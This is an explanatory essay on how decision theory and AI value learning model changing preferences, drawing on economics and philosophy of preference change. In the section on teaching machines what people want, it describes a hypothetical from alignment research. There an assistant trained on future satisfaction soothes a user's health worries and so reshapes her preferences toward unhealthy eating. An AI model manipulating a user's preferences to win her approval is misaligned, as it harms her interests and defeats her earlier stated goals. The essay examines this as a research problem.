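# Preferences that change: models in decision theory and in value learning for AI

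## What it means for a preference to change

Decision theory is the study of how people and other agents choose, and how they ought to choose, given what they want and believe. In most of it, the agent's preferences are fixed before the decision, and the best act is the one that best serves them. But people's preferences change with age, hunger and company, and some choices, such as having a child, moving abroad or taking up a drug, change the preferences of the person who makes them. Economists and philosophers have modeled such cases for decades. AI researchers now work on the same problem, because a system that learns what someone wants and acts on it needs some way to respond when that person's wants change.

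### Preference, utility and expected utility

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they relate two things, such as two holidays, whereas a single holiday can be called good on its own. They are subjective because they belong to a person or group, who may prefer what everyone else considers the worse of two things. Decision theorists usually also require the ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa.

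A utility function represents a preference ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Earlier economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and derived preferences from it. In the modern account, the ranking comes first and the numbers only represent it.

Most acts have uncertain results, so decision theorists evaluate them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a diner is deciding whether to eat a plate of sushi. Eating it has utility 10 if the fish is fresh and −20 if it is old, and leaving it has utility 4 either way. The diner thinks the fish is 95% likely to be fresh. The expected utility of eating is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, which is higher than 4, so the diner eats.

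Such numbers come from choices between gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. We set the best outcome at 10 and the worst at −20, which are arbitrary values, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. We then find the chance of freshness at which the diner is indifferent between eating and leaving the plate. If that chance is 80%, leaving the plate must have utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The gaps between the numbers therefore matter, as well as their order. If we change the −20 to 3.9, the outcomes stay in the same order, but the numbers now describe someone who hardly minds old fish, and eating has the higher expected utility even when the fish is 95% likely to be old.

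### Sushi, rain and mustard

Lang and van der Torre describe three everyday cases in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*. One person wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that it contains old fish, and no longer wants any. Another wants to take a walk on a fine afternoon until it starts to rain. A third grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard and starts to like another brand better. We would ordinarily say that all three have changed their preferences, but only the mustard eater has come to want something different for its own sake.

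The diner could be in four situations: eating fresh fish, eating old fish, not eating when the fish is fresh, and not eating when it is old. Before the news, the diner ranks eating fresh fish highest, not eating in the middle (whether or not the fish is fresh) and eating old fish lowest. The news leaves this ranking unchanged but alters how plausible each situation is. Lang and van der Torre analyse "I'd rather eat" as comparing the most plausible situation in which the diner eats with the most plausible one in which the diner doesn't. The fish in the most plausible eating situation was fresh before the news and is old after it. In the numerical example above, the probability that the fish is fresh drops from 95% to, say, 5%. The expected utility of eating falls to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−20) = −18.5, while the utilities 10, 4 and −20 stay the same.

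The walker's ranking also stays the same: a walk in the sun is better than staying in, which is better than a walk in the rain. But the diner had been wrong about the fish from the start, whereas the walker was right about the weather until it changed. Logicians call it *revision* when someone corrects their beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, and *update* when someone changes their beliefs because the world has changed. In both cases the change in preference is belief-driven, meaning that the person prefers a different act only because they now believe something different.

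The mustard case has no such explanation. The recipe and price are the same, and the eater has learnt nothing new about either brand, so the eater's ranking of complete situations has itself changed. This is a taste change, a change in what someone wants for its own sake while their beliefs stay the same.

Taste changes are also harder to model. For news about fish, probability theory supplies a rule for updating beliefs, and the new preference between acts follows. No equally standard rule exists for a change in taste, such as the one about mustard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who ranks brand A above brand B and B above brand C, then comes to like C better than A. The new order might be C, A, B or C, B, A. If only C has moved, it is C, A, B, but the new preference for C over A does not show whether anything else moved too.

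Whether a preference has changed depends partly on how finely a model describes the world. Lang and van der Torre point out that if the model distinguishes only eating from not eating, and leaves out freshness, then the ranking of situations does reverse when the news about the fish arrives. In another of their examples, a flat-hunter cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery, after which quality matters most to her. Whether she has changed or the world has depends on whether the model includes her in the world, which Lang and van der Torre regard as the modeller's choice.

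News can also cause a change in taste without being a reason for one. A diner who is sick all night after eating bad sushi may be unable to face sushi for years, even when they know it is fresh. They learned something about one plate, but the lasting change is in their ranking, which now places eating fresh sushi below not eating. To tell a change in taste from a change in belief, one can hold the person's beliefs fixed and ask whether they would still rank complete situations as before.

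This test assumes that beliefs and preferences are separate states of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed instead to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, and economists still often infer preferences from choices (they call these "revealed preferences"). But an observer who sees only that one person pushes away a plate and another reaches for a different jar cannot tell a belief-driven change from a taste change without some evidence of what each person believes. Philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind argue similarly that someone's choice of university, for example, depends on what they expect it to lead to as well as on how they value that.

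### Fixed preferences, and why they are convenient

A model holds a person's preferences fixed when it uses the same utility function for them regardless of what they learn, whom they meet or what they choose. Probabilities, prices, incomes and the available options can still change.

The attraction of treating tastes as fixed is that any change in behaviour must then have a cause that an outsider can look for. If a family buys less beef this year, it faces a higher price, has less money, or has read something about beef. Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the classic defence of this approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They hypothesised that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so an economist should explain differences in behaviour by searching for differences in prices or incomes. They opposed the view that an economist who traces behaviour to a difference in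 tastes has finished the inquiry and can leave the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. Their approach imposes discipline, because a change in tastes can explain any behaviour, and an economist who is free to assume one can rescue any failed prediction.

Fixed preferences also provide a standard for judging outcomes. If a person has the same utility function before and after a new policy, it makes sense to ask whether the policy left them better off by that function. If the policy changed the function, there are two standards, and they may give different answers.

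Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, finds the assumption that preferences are given in Thomas Hobbes, who invited his readers to think of men as having sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to one another. A theory of such people doesn't need to explain how they came to want what they want. Bowles grants that this greatly simplifies the economist's task, but he objects that when the policies or institutions under study affect preferences, an economist who ignores the effect can neither predict their consequences accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

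Economists call preferences *exogenous* when they enter a model from outside and nothing in the model alters them. Fehr and Hoff, in *Tastes, Castes, and Culture*, describe this as the traditional treatment, in which neither beliefs nor constraints influence what people prefer, so only a change in the feasible alternatives can explain a change in behaviour. Preferences are *endogenous* when processes inside the model shape them, such as past choices, social contact or the act being considered. Preferences can then also influence the processes that shape them. In the example from *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, exposure to risk in markets shapes people's attitudes to risk, and preferences in turn help determine what markets produce.

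A preference can change without being endogenous. If a model makes a person's liking for loud music fade by a set amount each year, regardless of everything else in the model, that liking is exogenous.

Not every effect on behaviour is an effect on preferences. Bowles distinguishes the effect of an institution's incentives on people's behaviour from the institution's effect on the people themselves. Suppose a commuter moves to a city where parking is very expensive and starts cycling to work. So far, the commuter is only responding to a price. If they later move to a town with free parking and keep cycling, and not just because they have learned that cycling is quicker than they thought, then living in the city has probably changed what they want. For Bowles, the mark of an endogenous preference is that it forms in one setting and helps to explain behaviour in others.

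### Teaching machines what people want

Value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want and act on it, also usually assumes that preferences are fixed. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn the highest total reward it can on average. The reward function, written *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) in standard notation, gives the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′. A designer can write this function by hand for a board game, but nobody can write one that captures everything a person wants from an assistant, so researchers estimate it from what people do and say.

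*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of learning a reward function from people's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people say which of two responses they prefer, and researchers fit a reward function that gives the preferred responses higher scores, then train the system to score well. Both approaches allow for mistakes. The most common assumption is that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. With *β* = 1 and two answers of utility 2 and 1, the person picks the better answer about 73% of the time. At *β* = 0 they choose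 at random, and as *β* grows they hardly ever choose the worse answer.

These methods all assume that the data reflect a single function. Suppose a user picks short answers over long ones ten times in spring, and long over short ten times in autumn. A method that assumes a single function pools the twenty choices and gives short and long answers equal scores, as though the user did not care about length, when they did in both seasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same weakness in direct preference optimisation, a related method that trains the system on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), most approaches to aligning AI with human preferences still treat those preferences as fixed targets.

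*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses a short example to show where the assumption that preferences are static fails. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

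Her second request could have any of the causes that distinguish the sushi case from the mustard case. If her doctor has given her the all-clear, or she is stuck somewhere with nothing else open, her tastes may not have changed, and the earlier Alice might well agree to the burger if she knew the facts. But if Alice now cares less about her health, the assistant sides with the later Alice by ordering the food or with the earlier Alice by refusing. The earlier Alice can argue that she foresaw this kind of request and wanted the assistant to turn it down, while the later Alice can reply that it is her dinner and her body.

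Carroll and colleagues then make the case harder. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learnt during training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes her, and Alice settles into eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified and call it manipulation.

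Economists would call Alice's later preference endogenous, because the assistant's conduct helped produce it. "Do what Alice wants" therefore no longer specifies one course of action, and an assistant that aims only at her eventual approval has a reason to change her preferences instead of working on her diet. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should optimise when those preferences change over time, and they build a formal model of such cases.

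## Whether one fixed utility function can explain every change

Alice may have always wanted pleasant days, with salads and burgers as ways of having them at different times. If so, her assistant has one utility function to serve and only needs to find it. Stigler and Becker believed that economists could find such constant wants behind apparent changes of taste. Their critics doubt it, and some doubt that a utility function describes a person well even when the person's preferences stay the same.

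### What a utility function leaves out

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that designers of value-learning systems cannot use the standard concept of preference as their definition of human values, mainly because it treats preferences as black boxes. It defines a preference as a function from the state of the person and the state of the world to a choice, without describing how the person arrives at that choice. This is very useful to economists, who can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but a system that is supposed to act on someone's behalf may need those reasons. Sotala considers this a much more serious problem than the best-known complaint against the concept, which is that people choose inconsistently, so no utility function fits them exactly.

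Utility theory is compatible with studying what produces a person's preferences, though. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent any ranking of gambles that meets certain conditions, wherever the ranking came from. The theorem therefore still holds if a modeller adds a psychological account of the ranking. The complaint applies to people who learn the ranking and don't try to explain it.

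Much the same is true of one of Sotala's examples of inner conflict. In "Less Is More", a test of self-control, a child sees a tray of five treats and a tray of two, points at one, and receives the treats on the *other*. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, and so get two treats, even though they understand the rule. An observer who reads preferences off choices would conclude that these children prefer two treats to five. Allowing for random error doesn't help, because the usual formula for noisy choice makes the better option at least as likely as the worse one, however unreliable the person is. A learner that uses this formula will still infer that a child who loses most rounds prefers fewer treats. To recover an ordinary utility function on which five treats beat two, it would need to model the particular mistake, which is that small children find it hard not to point at what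 they want.

The addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it is a harder case. A utility function can represent part of this conflict if the outcomes include the addict's cravings. Suppose a life without craving or drugs has utility 10, craving the drug and taking it has utility 4, and craving it and going without has utility 0. Someone with these utilities takes the drug today and would pay for a cure. But the same utilities also fit someone who takes the drug happily today and merely thinks life without the craving would be more convenient. A utility function has to rank today's dose above, below or level with abstaining, so it cannot represent a person who is pulled both ways. Sotala's objection does apply to the theory here.

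Sotala also objects that utility functions ignore experience. Wanting something and liking it depend on distinct brain processes, and Sotala finds it intuitive that what people both want and like should count for more than what they only want. A utility function derived from choices assigns the same value to a treat and an unenjoyable compulsion if a person is equally motivated to choose them. Decision theorists can fairly reply that they stopped using utility to measure pleasure long ago. The objection then applies to anyone who uses utility to measure how well a person's life is going.

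Another objection to utility theory is that it has no model of changing values, and this is a real gap. Preferences can depend on a person's state, so one function could describe a diner both when hungry and when full. But the theory has no rule for how that state changes, so nobody can use it to predict what the diner will want in ten years.

Sotala's last objection concerns new situations. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes arrived, it became unclear whether landowners could forbid flights over their land. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Justice Douglas pointed out that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it did landowners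 little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred to own the sky could not have reached that judgement. In principle, a complete utility function already assigns a value to a world full of aircraft, but a learner could not have discovered that value from choices people made before aircraft existed. To make a good guess, the learner would have to know why landowners wanted to own the sky.

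### Constant wants and growing skills

Stigler and Becker replied with a theory in which a household combines the goods it buys with time and skill to produce what they call *commodities*, such as the appreciation of music. The household's utility function is defined over these commodities and never changes. The goods matter only as inputs, and their usefulness as inputs can rise or fall.

The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. This looks like a plain case of a taste that grows with use. Stigler and Becker instead give the listener a fixed utility function *U*(*M*, *Z*), where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is everything else the listener consumes. The listener produces appreciation from listening time *t* and a stock of skill *S*, which Stigler and Becker call music capital:

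*M* = *f*(*t*, *S*)

The stock of skill depends on education and on how much appreciation the listener produced in earlier years, so listening today makes every later hour of listening more rewarding.

Nobody sells music appreciation, but it has what economists call a shadow price, which is the cost to the listener of producing one more unit:

*π* = *w* / *MP* − *A*

Here *w* is the hourly wage that the listener gives up, *MP* is the appreciation an additional hour produces, and *A* is the value of the time that today's listening will save in the future by building up skill. Stigler and Becker give only the algebra, so the figures in this example are invented. The wage is £20 an hour. At the age of twenty, an hour of listening produces one unit of appreciation, and the future saving is worth £5, so a unit costs 20/1 − 5 = £15. By forty, the listener has learned to follow a fugue, and an hour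 produces two units. The future saving has dropped to £2 because fewer years remain, so a unit now costs 20/2 − 2 = £8. The listener consumes more music appreciation at forty because its price has fallen, while the utility function has stayed the same.

Under this theory, the time the listener spends on music can rise or fall. If the listener consumed three units in three hours at twenty, then at forty eight units might take four hours, and four units only two. Hours rise only if the listener's demand is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price. Stigler and Becker expected this to surprise readers, who might suppose that a person addicted to music would be insensitive to its price.

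Heroin reverses the signs, because each use reduces the stock of capital with which the user produces the commodity, euphoria. *A* is now a future cost that the user must add to the price. Suppose one dose at first yields ten units of euphoria and later yields only four. Euphoria has become more expensive, so the user settles for eight units instead of ten, but eight units now take two doses. The user takes twice as much heroin and gets less euphoria, with the same utility function throughout. This requires inelastic demand for euphoria, so that the user cuts back only a little as the price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people usually suppose that addiction makes demand inelastic.

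One testable prediction is that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' use only slightly and mainly take their money, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good should reduce its use a good deal. The theory also implies, uncomfortably, that someone who foresees all the consequences of heroin and uses it anyway is better off, by their own fixed utility function, than if somebody had stopped them. Stigler and Becker add that such a user would gain still more from a technology that reduced the harmful effects, such as methadone. Their account can explain why an addict might want treatment, but only as a wish for euphoria with less harm. It can't explain the addict in Sotala's example, who wants to be rid of the desire itself, because no price measures that wish.

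Stigler and Becker extend the approach to habit, advertising and fashion. When a country develops economically, the young usually change their ways more than the old. Stigler and Becker argue that this may happen even if young and old have identical preferences, because the old have spent decades acquiring skills that suit the old conditions and have few years left to benefit from new ones. People often attribute the difference instead to the young being easily dazzled. An advertisement, on their account, has the same effect as a price cut, because it leads people to believe, correctly or not, that a product yields more of some commodity than they had thought. Fashionable clothes yield social distinction. One person's distinction largely reduces other people's, so someone whose neighbours start dressing better has to buy new clothes to keep the same standing. This would explain why there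 are fashions in coats, which everyone sees and which soon wear out, but not in pistons. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) later organised such cases around two stocks of capital, a personal one from past experience and a social one from the influence of others.

This partly answers Sotala's objection. It gives reasons for wanting a concert ticket instead of leaving the preference as a black box, and it gives a rule for how behaviour changes. It would also help with the landowners, because if they wanted the sky for light and quiet, they lose little when an aircraft passes at thirty thousand feet.

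Data on listening habits do not settle whether Stigler and Becker's theory is true. *Demand*, a survey of the economics of culture, reports Italian data in which people who made music themselves had broad listening habits, whereas those who did not mostly kept to pop. The musicians may have built up the skill that Stigler and Becker describe. They may instead have discovered through experience what they like, as in a rival theory the survey also covers, called learning by consuming. It is also possible that playing the cello simply makes people love string quartets.

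Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, treat preferences as real mental states that depend on the brain. They argue that because heroin interferes with normal brain function, it would be surprising if it never altered what users fundamentally want. They expect some ordinary events, such as growing up and pregnancy, to alter fundamental preferences too. Anyone who insists that tastes are constant needs to argue that these events leave the relevant parts of the brain unchanged, and Stigler and Becker give no such argument. But the biology alone doesn't settle the question. Tolerance to heroin is also a bodily change, and Stigler and Becker would count it as a loss of euphoric capital. Refuting them would require evidence that the drug changed what the user wanted, and not only how much of it a dose provides.

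Strohmaier and Messerli also dispute the claim that no other approach is as general and powerful as assuming fixed tastes. Models in which tastes can change are at least as general, because they include models with fixed tastes as a special case. The advantage of fixed tastes must then be simplicity, but explanations that rely on them can easily become complicated. To explain heroin use, Stigler and Becker had to add an unseen commodity, a stock of capital that runs down, and an inelastic demand. Sometimes it will be simpler to suppose that the person's tastes changed. Strohmaier and Messerli nonetheless advise people who believe in changing tastes to try explanations like Stigler and Becker's first, because it is too easy to solve a puzzle by postulating a new taste.

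### One walk and three kinds of change

Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) examines how much fixed tastes can explain. Becker's thesis is that people maximise expected utility according to fixed and universal tastes, and that this provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. Bradley's three models differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, only a person's information changes. In Jeffrey conditioning, their prior beliefs can change as well. In generalised conditioning, their fundamental desires can also change, meaning desires that do not derive from other desires together with beliefs.

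Suppose a person assigns utility 8 to a walk in the sun, −4 to a walk in the rain, and 3 to staying in, whatever the weather. Suppose they also think there is a 25% chance of rain. Going out then has expected utility 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) = 5, which is more than the 3 from staying in, so they decide to go out.

On opening it, the walker finds that it is raining. Classical conditioning is the rule for learning that something is certainly true. If *p* gives someone's old probabilities and they learn *A*, their new probabilities are

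*q*(*X*) = *p*(*X* | *A*)

where the right-hand side is the probability they already gave to *X* on the supposition that *A* is true. The probability of rain goes to 1, a walk is now worth −4, and the walker stays in. The same rule covers desires: the person adopts as their actual preferences the ones they already held on the supposition of *A*. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. A phone call settles the menu, and the guest takes the bottle that went with the correct supposition. The guest's liking for wine has not changed at all.

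Now suppose that the walker never opens the door, but hears a forecast that raises the chance of rain to 60%. Jeffrey's rule handles changes in belief that stop short of certainty. The person first divides the possibilities into cases *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and experience gives these cases new probabilities. Everything else follows:

*q*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*X* | *Aᵢ*) × *q*(*Aᵢ*)

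The sum runs over all the cases. For instance, suppose the path is muddy on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. When the chance of rain rises from 25% to 60%, the chance of mud rises from 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. The walker's desires and view of how rain leads to mud stay the same. A walk is now worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8, so the walker again stays in. With these utilities, any chance of rain above about 42% keeps the walker at home.

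Jeffrey's rule is arguably unnecessary here if the walker has an opinion about the forecaster's record, because the walker learned for certain what the forecaster said. If the walker believes the forecaster predicts rain on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, classical conditioning on the prediction gives a chance of rain of 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.15), or 60%. But people often have no such definite evidence. The sky looks a little darker, and the walker's confidence shifts, though no sentence states what they have learned.

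In both cases the walker changed plans only because of a belief about the weather. Bradley points out that beliefs can affect preferences in two ways. If someone learns that red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack and white wine does not, red becomes more attractive because of its likely effects. A hay fever sufferer who hears that the pollen count is low becomes keener to eat outside because low pollen makes outside a better place to eat, even though eating there has no effect on the pollen. A theory with fixed tastes can explain both kinds of change.

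A fixed utility function cannot so easily explain a walker who comes to like rain. Suppose the utility of a walk in the rain rises from −4 to 6 while every belief about the weather stays the same. Neither classical nor Jeffrey conditioning can produce this change, because both assume what Bradley calls rigidity, which here means that the walker's preferences on the supposition of rain stay the same when only the chance of rain changes. This walker's preference on that supposition did change, from staying in to going out, and no forecast could have caused that.

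Generalised conditioning can represent the change if the cases are more specific: walking in the rain, walking in the sun and staying in. The desirability of each case may now change as well as its probability. If *v* stands for desirability before the change and *v*\* for desirability after it, the rule is

*v*\*(*X*) = Σ [*v*(*X* and *Aᵢ*) + *v*\*(*Aᵢ*) − *v*(*Aᵢ*)] × *q*(*Aᵢ* | *X*)

When beliefs stay the same, the rule is simpler: an option's new desirability is its old desirability plus the sum of the changes in the desirability of each case, weighted by the probability of that case given the option. A walk was worth 0.8, and the chance of rain is still 60%. Walking in the rain has gained 10 points, so a walk is now worth 0.8 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8, and the walker goes out. Any other plan also gains in proportion to the chance that it will involve walking in the rain. A weekend in a town where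 that chance is 80% gains 8 points.

Bradley intends these rules to cover only the rational effects of learning something. The experience of learning it may well also change a person's attitudes in ways that have little to do with the information. For example, someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may come away with different desires from someone who reads the same fact. The same is true of learning about the effects of alcohol by drinking it.

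The first two models cover much of ordinary life but not changes in fundamental desire. The third covers those as well. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) reports Bradley's result that, for any state of mind before a change and any state after it, there is some way of dividing up the possibilities on which generalised conditioning leads from one to the other, so the model doesn't rule out any change. It gives the consequences of a new liking for rain, but it doesn't explain why the walker acquired it or settle whether the walker could equally have come to hate the sun.

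Bradley's model can also leave open how related preferences should change. Grüne-Yanoff compares it with Sven Ove Hansson's logic of preference revision, which starts from individual comparisons instead of numbers. Suppose someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent, they could move Afghan to the bottom, move Chinese to the top, or reverse the whole order. Bradley's model needs new desirabilities for all three as inputs, so it does not choose among these options. Hansson's method counts the comparisons each option reverses. Moving Afghan or Chinese reverses two, while reversing the whole order reverses all three, so the method excludes the last as a larger change than necessary. Grüne-Yanoff defends favouring small changes by arguing that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences store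 the results of past thinking, and that long-term plans need some stability. A larger change can still be justified if there is a good reason for it. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs, someone who goes off one may reasonably go off the other. Hansson's method does not easily accommodate such reasons, and it still leaves a tie between moving Afghan and moving Chinese.

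### Ice cream, broccoli and an unwritten novel

Economists assume fixed tastes mainly to explain behaviour. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks whether the same assumption is also a good guide to making decisions. He considers a view he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution, which holds that a person's values never really change and that people should decide by the values that underlie the apparent changes.

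A fixed utility function works well for explaining changes in taste for ice cream. Suppose someone prefers the sharpness of lemon sorbet on Mondays and the richness of dark chocolate on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to deliver a tub of one or the other on Friday. The person should clearly ask for chocolate. They value the same thing all week, the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew compares this to exchange rates. If £10 buys more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, someone who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday wants purchasing power on both days.

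To apply the view to a longer period, one adds up how much of the constant good the person gets at each moment. Suppose that lemon gives 8 units of pleasure on Monday and 4 on Friday, and chocolate gives 5 on Monday and 9 on Friday. A week with lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday gives 17 units in total, and a week with the reverse order gives 9. Both weeks contain the same two tubs, and a single utility function explains why the first week is better.

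Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli. When Pettigrew told him that he might learn to like it, his brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke depends on obviously bad reasoning, which the fixed-taste view correctly rejects and explains. If he will enjoy broccoli in two months, eating it then will give him pleasure, which he values now and will still value then. His present disgust reflects only how broccoli affects him today.

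The view gives the wrong answer for Chinara, a would-be novelist. From talking to other writers, she expects to care very much about having written a novel for as long as she is writing, but little for the process or for half-finished manuscripts. Once the book is in the shops, she expects to no longer care much about having written it. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to start, since she would spend each day working towards something she valued highly. But she would never have the finished novel at a moment when she wanted it. Adding up how well her preferences are satisfied at each moment therefore gives the novel no credit, and ranks a mildly pleasant hobby above it.

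One could avoid this result by asking Chinara at each time how much she values her whole life, rather than just that moment. If she spends three years on the book, and in each of those years gives 10 to a life that includes the finished novel, the novel receives 30 points even if nobody is left at the end to enjoy it. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because he regards it as a form of his own theory, in which people decide by combining what they value at different times. But it abandons the original claim, because it lets Chinara's values change over time and keeps only the rule for adding them fixed.

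Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to name a constant want in cases like hers. With ice cream, the constant want is pleasure, and with currencies it is purchasing power. For someone who comes to care more about conformity after joining the police, or less about literature after finishing a novel, the most natural candidate is *getting what one prefers at the time*. One could object that this only renames the problem, because what the person prefers at the time still changes. Pettigrew thinks the view survives this objection, since adding up moments still gives definite advice. He objects instead that the advice is bad. It ignores what people want for times other than the present, and it encourages any change in their values, however drastic, that would make them easier to satisfy.

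### Writing tastes into the outcome

A single utility function can always account for a change in preference if the outcomes include the person's tastes. For the walker who came to like rain, we can split a walk in the rain, whose utility rose from −4 to 6, into two outcomes: a walk in the rain by someone who dislikes rain, at −4, and a walk in the rain by someone who likes it, at 6. The function then stays the same, and the walker's change in taste is treated as a move from one outcome to another, much like a change in the weather.

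The method is completely general. If a person has utility function *u*₁ in one condition and *u*₂ in another, we can define a single function *U* by

*U*(outcome, condition *i*) = *uᵢ*(outcome)

and do the same for as many conditions as there are. No sequence of tastes, however erratic, could conflict with the claim that people have one fixed utility function in this sense. Lang and van der Torre's point that a modeller decides how finely to describe the world applies here in full force: with a fine enough description, no preference ever changes.

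A claim compatible with any behaviour cannot explain why people behave one way rather than another. Stigler and Becker partly concede this. They call their hypothesis trivial, because it only amounts to advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, but also demanding, because it requires economists not to give up and leave the problem to another science. Their theory gets its empirical content from additional assumptions, which could be false. They name a commodity, specify how past consumption affects the ability to produce it, and assume that people buy less of what becomes more expensive. If a tax on heroin drove most addicts to give it up, while a tax on concert tickets hardly affected music lovers, that would be evidence against their account of addiction, though a believer in fixed utility functions could still write down another such function.

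We can therefore test a redescription by checking whether anyone can identify the new item without looking at the choices it is supposed to explain. The pleasure of eating passes, because people can report it, and the pleasure someone takes in lemon on Monday helps to predict what they will order next Monday. Skill at listening passes if there is some way to test it, such as asking people to pick out a theme. "Whatever this person happened to want that day" fails, because we can identify it only from the choices themselves. Strohmaier and Messerli cite an objection by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List that applies even when a redescription fits the facts. A model that turns every change of taste into a change of information has to credit people with beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of possibilities, which makes their minds implausibly complicated.

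The view that fundamental desires change faces a version of the same test. Generalised conditioning can connect any two states of mind, so saying that someone's fundamental desires changed is, by itself, no more informative than saying that they stayed fixed under a finer description. It becomes informative when combined with an account of what changes desires and in which direction, such as a model of how hunger affects the appeal of food.

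Writing tastes into outcomes makes it harder to evaluate a choice about *whether* to acquire a taste. Suppose the walker could move to a rainy city and would come to like rain there. The combined function *U* then has to compare a walk in the rain as someone who loves rain with a walk in the sun as someone who hates it. The walker's ordinary choices do not settle that comparison. Adding 100 to every outcome in which the walker likes rain, or subtracting 100, would not affect the choices they make while their taste stays the same, but it could reverse whether *U* favors the move. The walker's decision about the move would reveal how they compare the two lives beforehand, but they might compare them differently after a year in the city. For broccoli the comparison is easy, because pleasure provides a common measure. Chinara has no such measure, so even with a single function that includes every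 possible taste, she would still have to decide which numbers to assign.

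## Preferences that depend on the body and the mind

Hunger, fear and habit change what people want, and we can often observe them separately from the choices they are supposed to explain. A doctor can measure blood sugar, and a diary can show how often someone has eaten out this year. Models that tie preferences to such conditions can therefore predict when a preference will change and in which direction.

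### One ranking for each condition

A state-dependent preference varies with the condition of the person who has it. Formally, the person has a separate ranking for each condition *s*, and *x* ≽ₛ *y* means that they rank *x* at least as high as *y* in condition *s*. A diner may rank pie above salad when hungry but reverse the ranking when full. Hunger affects how the diner ranks the two foods but is not itself one of the things ranked.

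Economists usually combine the rankings in one function *u*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is what the person consumes. Bushong (2024), in *Choice over Time*, illustrates it with *u*(pie, hungry) > *u*(pie, full) and *u*(coat, cold) > *u*(coat, warm). Unlike the rankings, these inequalities compare pie when hungry with pie when full. That comparison matters only when people can choose their condition, for example by skipping lunch before a feast.

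Hunger and fear pass within hours. Habits and addictions build up over time, so a modeller needs to know the person's past behaviour as well as their current state. Traits, such as a concern for healthy eating, last for years and mainly explain differences between people. Traits and passing states can also interact. *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (2024), a survey of 461 people, reports that the link between hunger and indulgent eating depends on how much people care about eating healthily. This may be one reason earlier studies of hunger disagreed.

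### Rats that had never needed salt

Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, so researchers can give them an appetite they have never felt before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Amy Tindell and colleagues did this. The rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of unpleasant solution three times as salty as seawater, and another before sugar water. A third tone signalled neither. The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, and at first only the sugar tone made them fire strongly. They then gave the rats drugs that depleted their sodium overnight, and played the tones again without any solution. The salt tone now produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, although the rats had never tasted salt while they needed it. The neurons'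 responses to the other two tones did not increase.

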